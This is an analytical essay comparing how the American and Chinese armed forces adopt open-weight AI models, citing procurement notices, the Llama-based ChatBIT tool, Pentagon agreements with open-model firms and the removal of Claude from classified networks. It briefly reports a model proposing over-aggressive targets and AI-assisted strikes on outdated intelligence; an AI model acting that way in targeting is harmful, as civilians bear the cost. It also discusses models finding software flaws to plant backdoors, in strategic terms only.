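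The PLA's purchasing notices show that it aims to cancel particular American advantages, a more specific aim than any in the national plans. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

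Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. The researchers found no orders for major weapons, which the PLA would presumably buy in secret. The requests also don't show whether the PLA received what it asked for. The notices are no longer online, so the findings are hard for others to check.

Contract records give mixed evidence of military-civil fusion. CSET counted 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organisations over the same two years. Of the 15 organisations that won the most, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutes with long ties to defence. Private companies do better with newer technology. They have won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025).

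### Open models in both armed forces

Neither Hegseth's strategy nor the defence chapters of China's plan mention open-weight models. The strategy's "open architectures" are systems with published interfaces, which let the Pentagon replace one company's component with another's. Both countries' armed forces have still sought open models.

The first well-documented Chinese military case used an American model. In June 2024, six researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool they had built by adapting Meta's Llama 2, a fairly small model from the previous year, to process intelligence and answer military questions. According to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them. The researchers did not disclose whether ChatBIT entered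 service. They had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, and a Meta executive doubted that this could have achieved much.

Days after that report, Meta opened Llama to American military contractors (Fortune, 2024). China's forces had already used the model without permission, so the ban on military use had mainly restrained the American side.

After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Chinese buyers turned to Chinese models. Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA notices over six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several, which the table sets beside the other documented cases:

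| User | Open model | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military researchers, 2024 | Meta's Llama 2 | Intelligence and decision support | Research paper |
| Researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aircraft maker, reported 2024 | Llama 2 | Training strategies for airborne electronic jamming | Research paper |
| PLA unit in Anhui, March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Cyber training range with "intelligent attack" | Request to suppliers |
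| PLA laboratory, May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Modelling radar and infrared signatures | Request for 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| PLA unit, August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | Request to suppliers |
| Pentagon, May 2026 | Models from Nvidia and Reflection | Work on classified networks | Agreements with the companies |

"DeepSeek-70B" is probably DeepSeek's retrained version of a Llama model of that size. If so, the laboratory wanted to run a Chinese adaptation of an American open model on American chips that it could not legally import.

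Chinese military researchers like DeepSeek's models because they need less computing power and run on Huawei's chips. But Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army academy who think the R1 model is too large for small drones, while the more compact V3 sometimes proposes over-aggressive targets. Others worry that an enemy could study or manipulate a model whose workings are partly public.

The Pentagon turned to open models partly to protect its supply of AI. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified work. According to DW, the eight include Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, calls open source "a new effort here at the department" and says that relying on one partner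 is irresponsible.

Michael was alluding to Anthropic. Hegseth's strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic wanted to limit some military uses of its closed model, Claude. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude from its classified networks. An open-weight developer can put similar limits in its licence, as Meta did, but it cannot switch off a copy that the Pentagon already has.

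There is less evidence that American forces use open models on closed networks than that they have arranged to. The May announcement gave no dates for the models' availability. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes how the software company Palantir will run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models for government agencies on machines cut off from outside networks, but its examples, such as food safety and highways, are civilian.

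### Why free models leave a contest

Open models have been useful to both armed forces, though not equally. The PLA can adapt both American and Chinese models, while the Pentagon has barred its staff from using DeepSeek. The PLA could probably get closed Chinese models too, so openness helps it mainly by letting hundreds of small suppliers and military laboratories experiment without needing the developer's cooperation.

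If both sides can get similar models, the advantage may go to the side that has better data, connects its systems better, has more chips or adapts its tactics sooner. Hegseth's list of American strengths supports this view, since it includes not only better models but also computing power, capital and operational data from two decades of combat "that no other military can replicate". China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its forces cannot download thousands of records of real strikes the way they can download a model. It is less certain how much those records would help against China, since most come from wars against opponents without a modern navy or air force.

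The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows how much of an AI system's value can lie outside the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer. The Pentagon gave itself six months for the removal, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September it was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October.

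Open models also make fast fielding more valuable. Suppose an American company releases a closed model, and an equally good open one appears $G$ days later. If American forces take $a$ days to put a new model into service and Chinese forces take $c$ days, American forces have the better model for

$$G + c - a$$

days. Raschka's estimate of the gap for the best open model was 93 days. If each side needs 30 days, the Americans keep the full 93. If they need 120 days and the Chinese still need 30, the lead falls to three days, and at 180 days the Chinese forces would be ahead by almost two months. With a gap of a year, the Americans could take 180 days and still lead for seven months. A Pentagon that expects open models to follow closely therefore has good reason to insist on a 30-day rule, although Hegseth gives only the pace of AI progress as his reason.

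Compute limits how widely either side can use its models. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They argue that restricting chips would slow the PLA by denying it hardware and by holding back the commercial laboratories whose models it adopts. Their records cannot show how many chips the PLA obtained, and many of the requests specify Chinese technology.

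The Maven system, which Palantir supplies, is the best-known example of large-scale AI use. It combines data from many sources and helps officers choose targets. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That pace depends on aircraft, missiles, sensors and trained staff as well as on a model. Claude was reportedly part of the system at the time.

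One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Whatever the cause, if strikes are judged by speed, a fast strike based on outdated intelligence would count as a success.

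### A temporary lead in cyber operations

The argument from data and integration is weakest for cyber operations. A better model for planning supply convoys helps only after thousands of people have learned to use it, but a model that finds unknown software flaws could be useful within days to a small team with a data centre. The team could break into an enemy's networks and leave backdoors before anyone else had a model good enough to find the same flaws.

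Such a lead could matter even if it were short. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are six or seven months behind on cyber tasks, and a war could begin and end in that time. The American government can also start using new models before the public does if developers give it early access under Trump's June 2026 order.

American intelligence agencies seem to place a high value on the newest models. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos before its public release, even though the administration was trying to ban the company from government work. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA would have had little reason to keep using a supplier its own government had blacklisted if it thought an older open model was good enough. Part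 of its interest is defensive, because it also tests new models for danger.

A cyber lead might not decide a war. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, and the most important military systems often run on isolated networks. A hidden way into an air-defence system may also stop working after a routine update. Even a short lead is dangerous, though, because a government could be tempted to fight sooner to avoid losing that access.

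Open models limit how long a country can keep a lead in cyber operations, but they cannot eliminate that lead while they remain months behind the most capable models. They also spread cyber capabilities to smaller states and criminal groups, so the leading country could have an advantage over its main rival and still be less safe than before.
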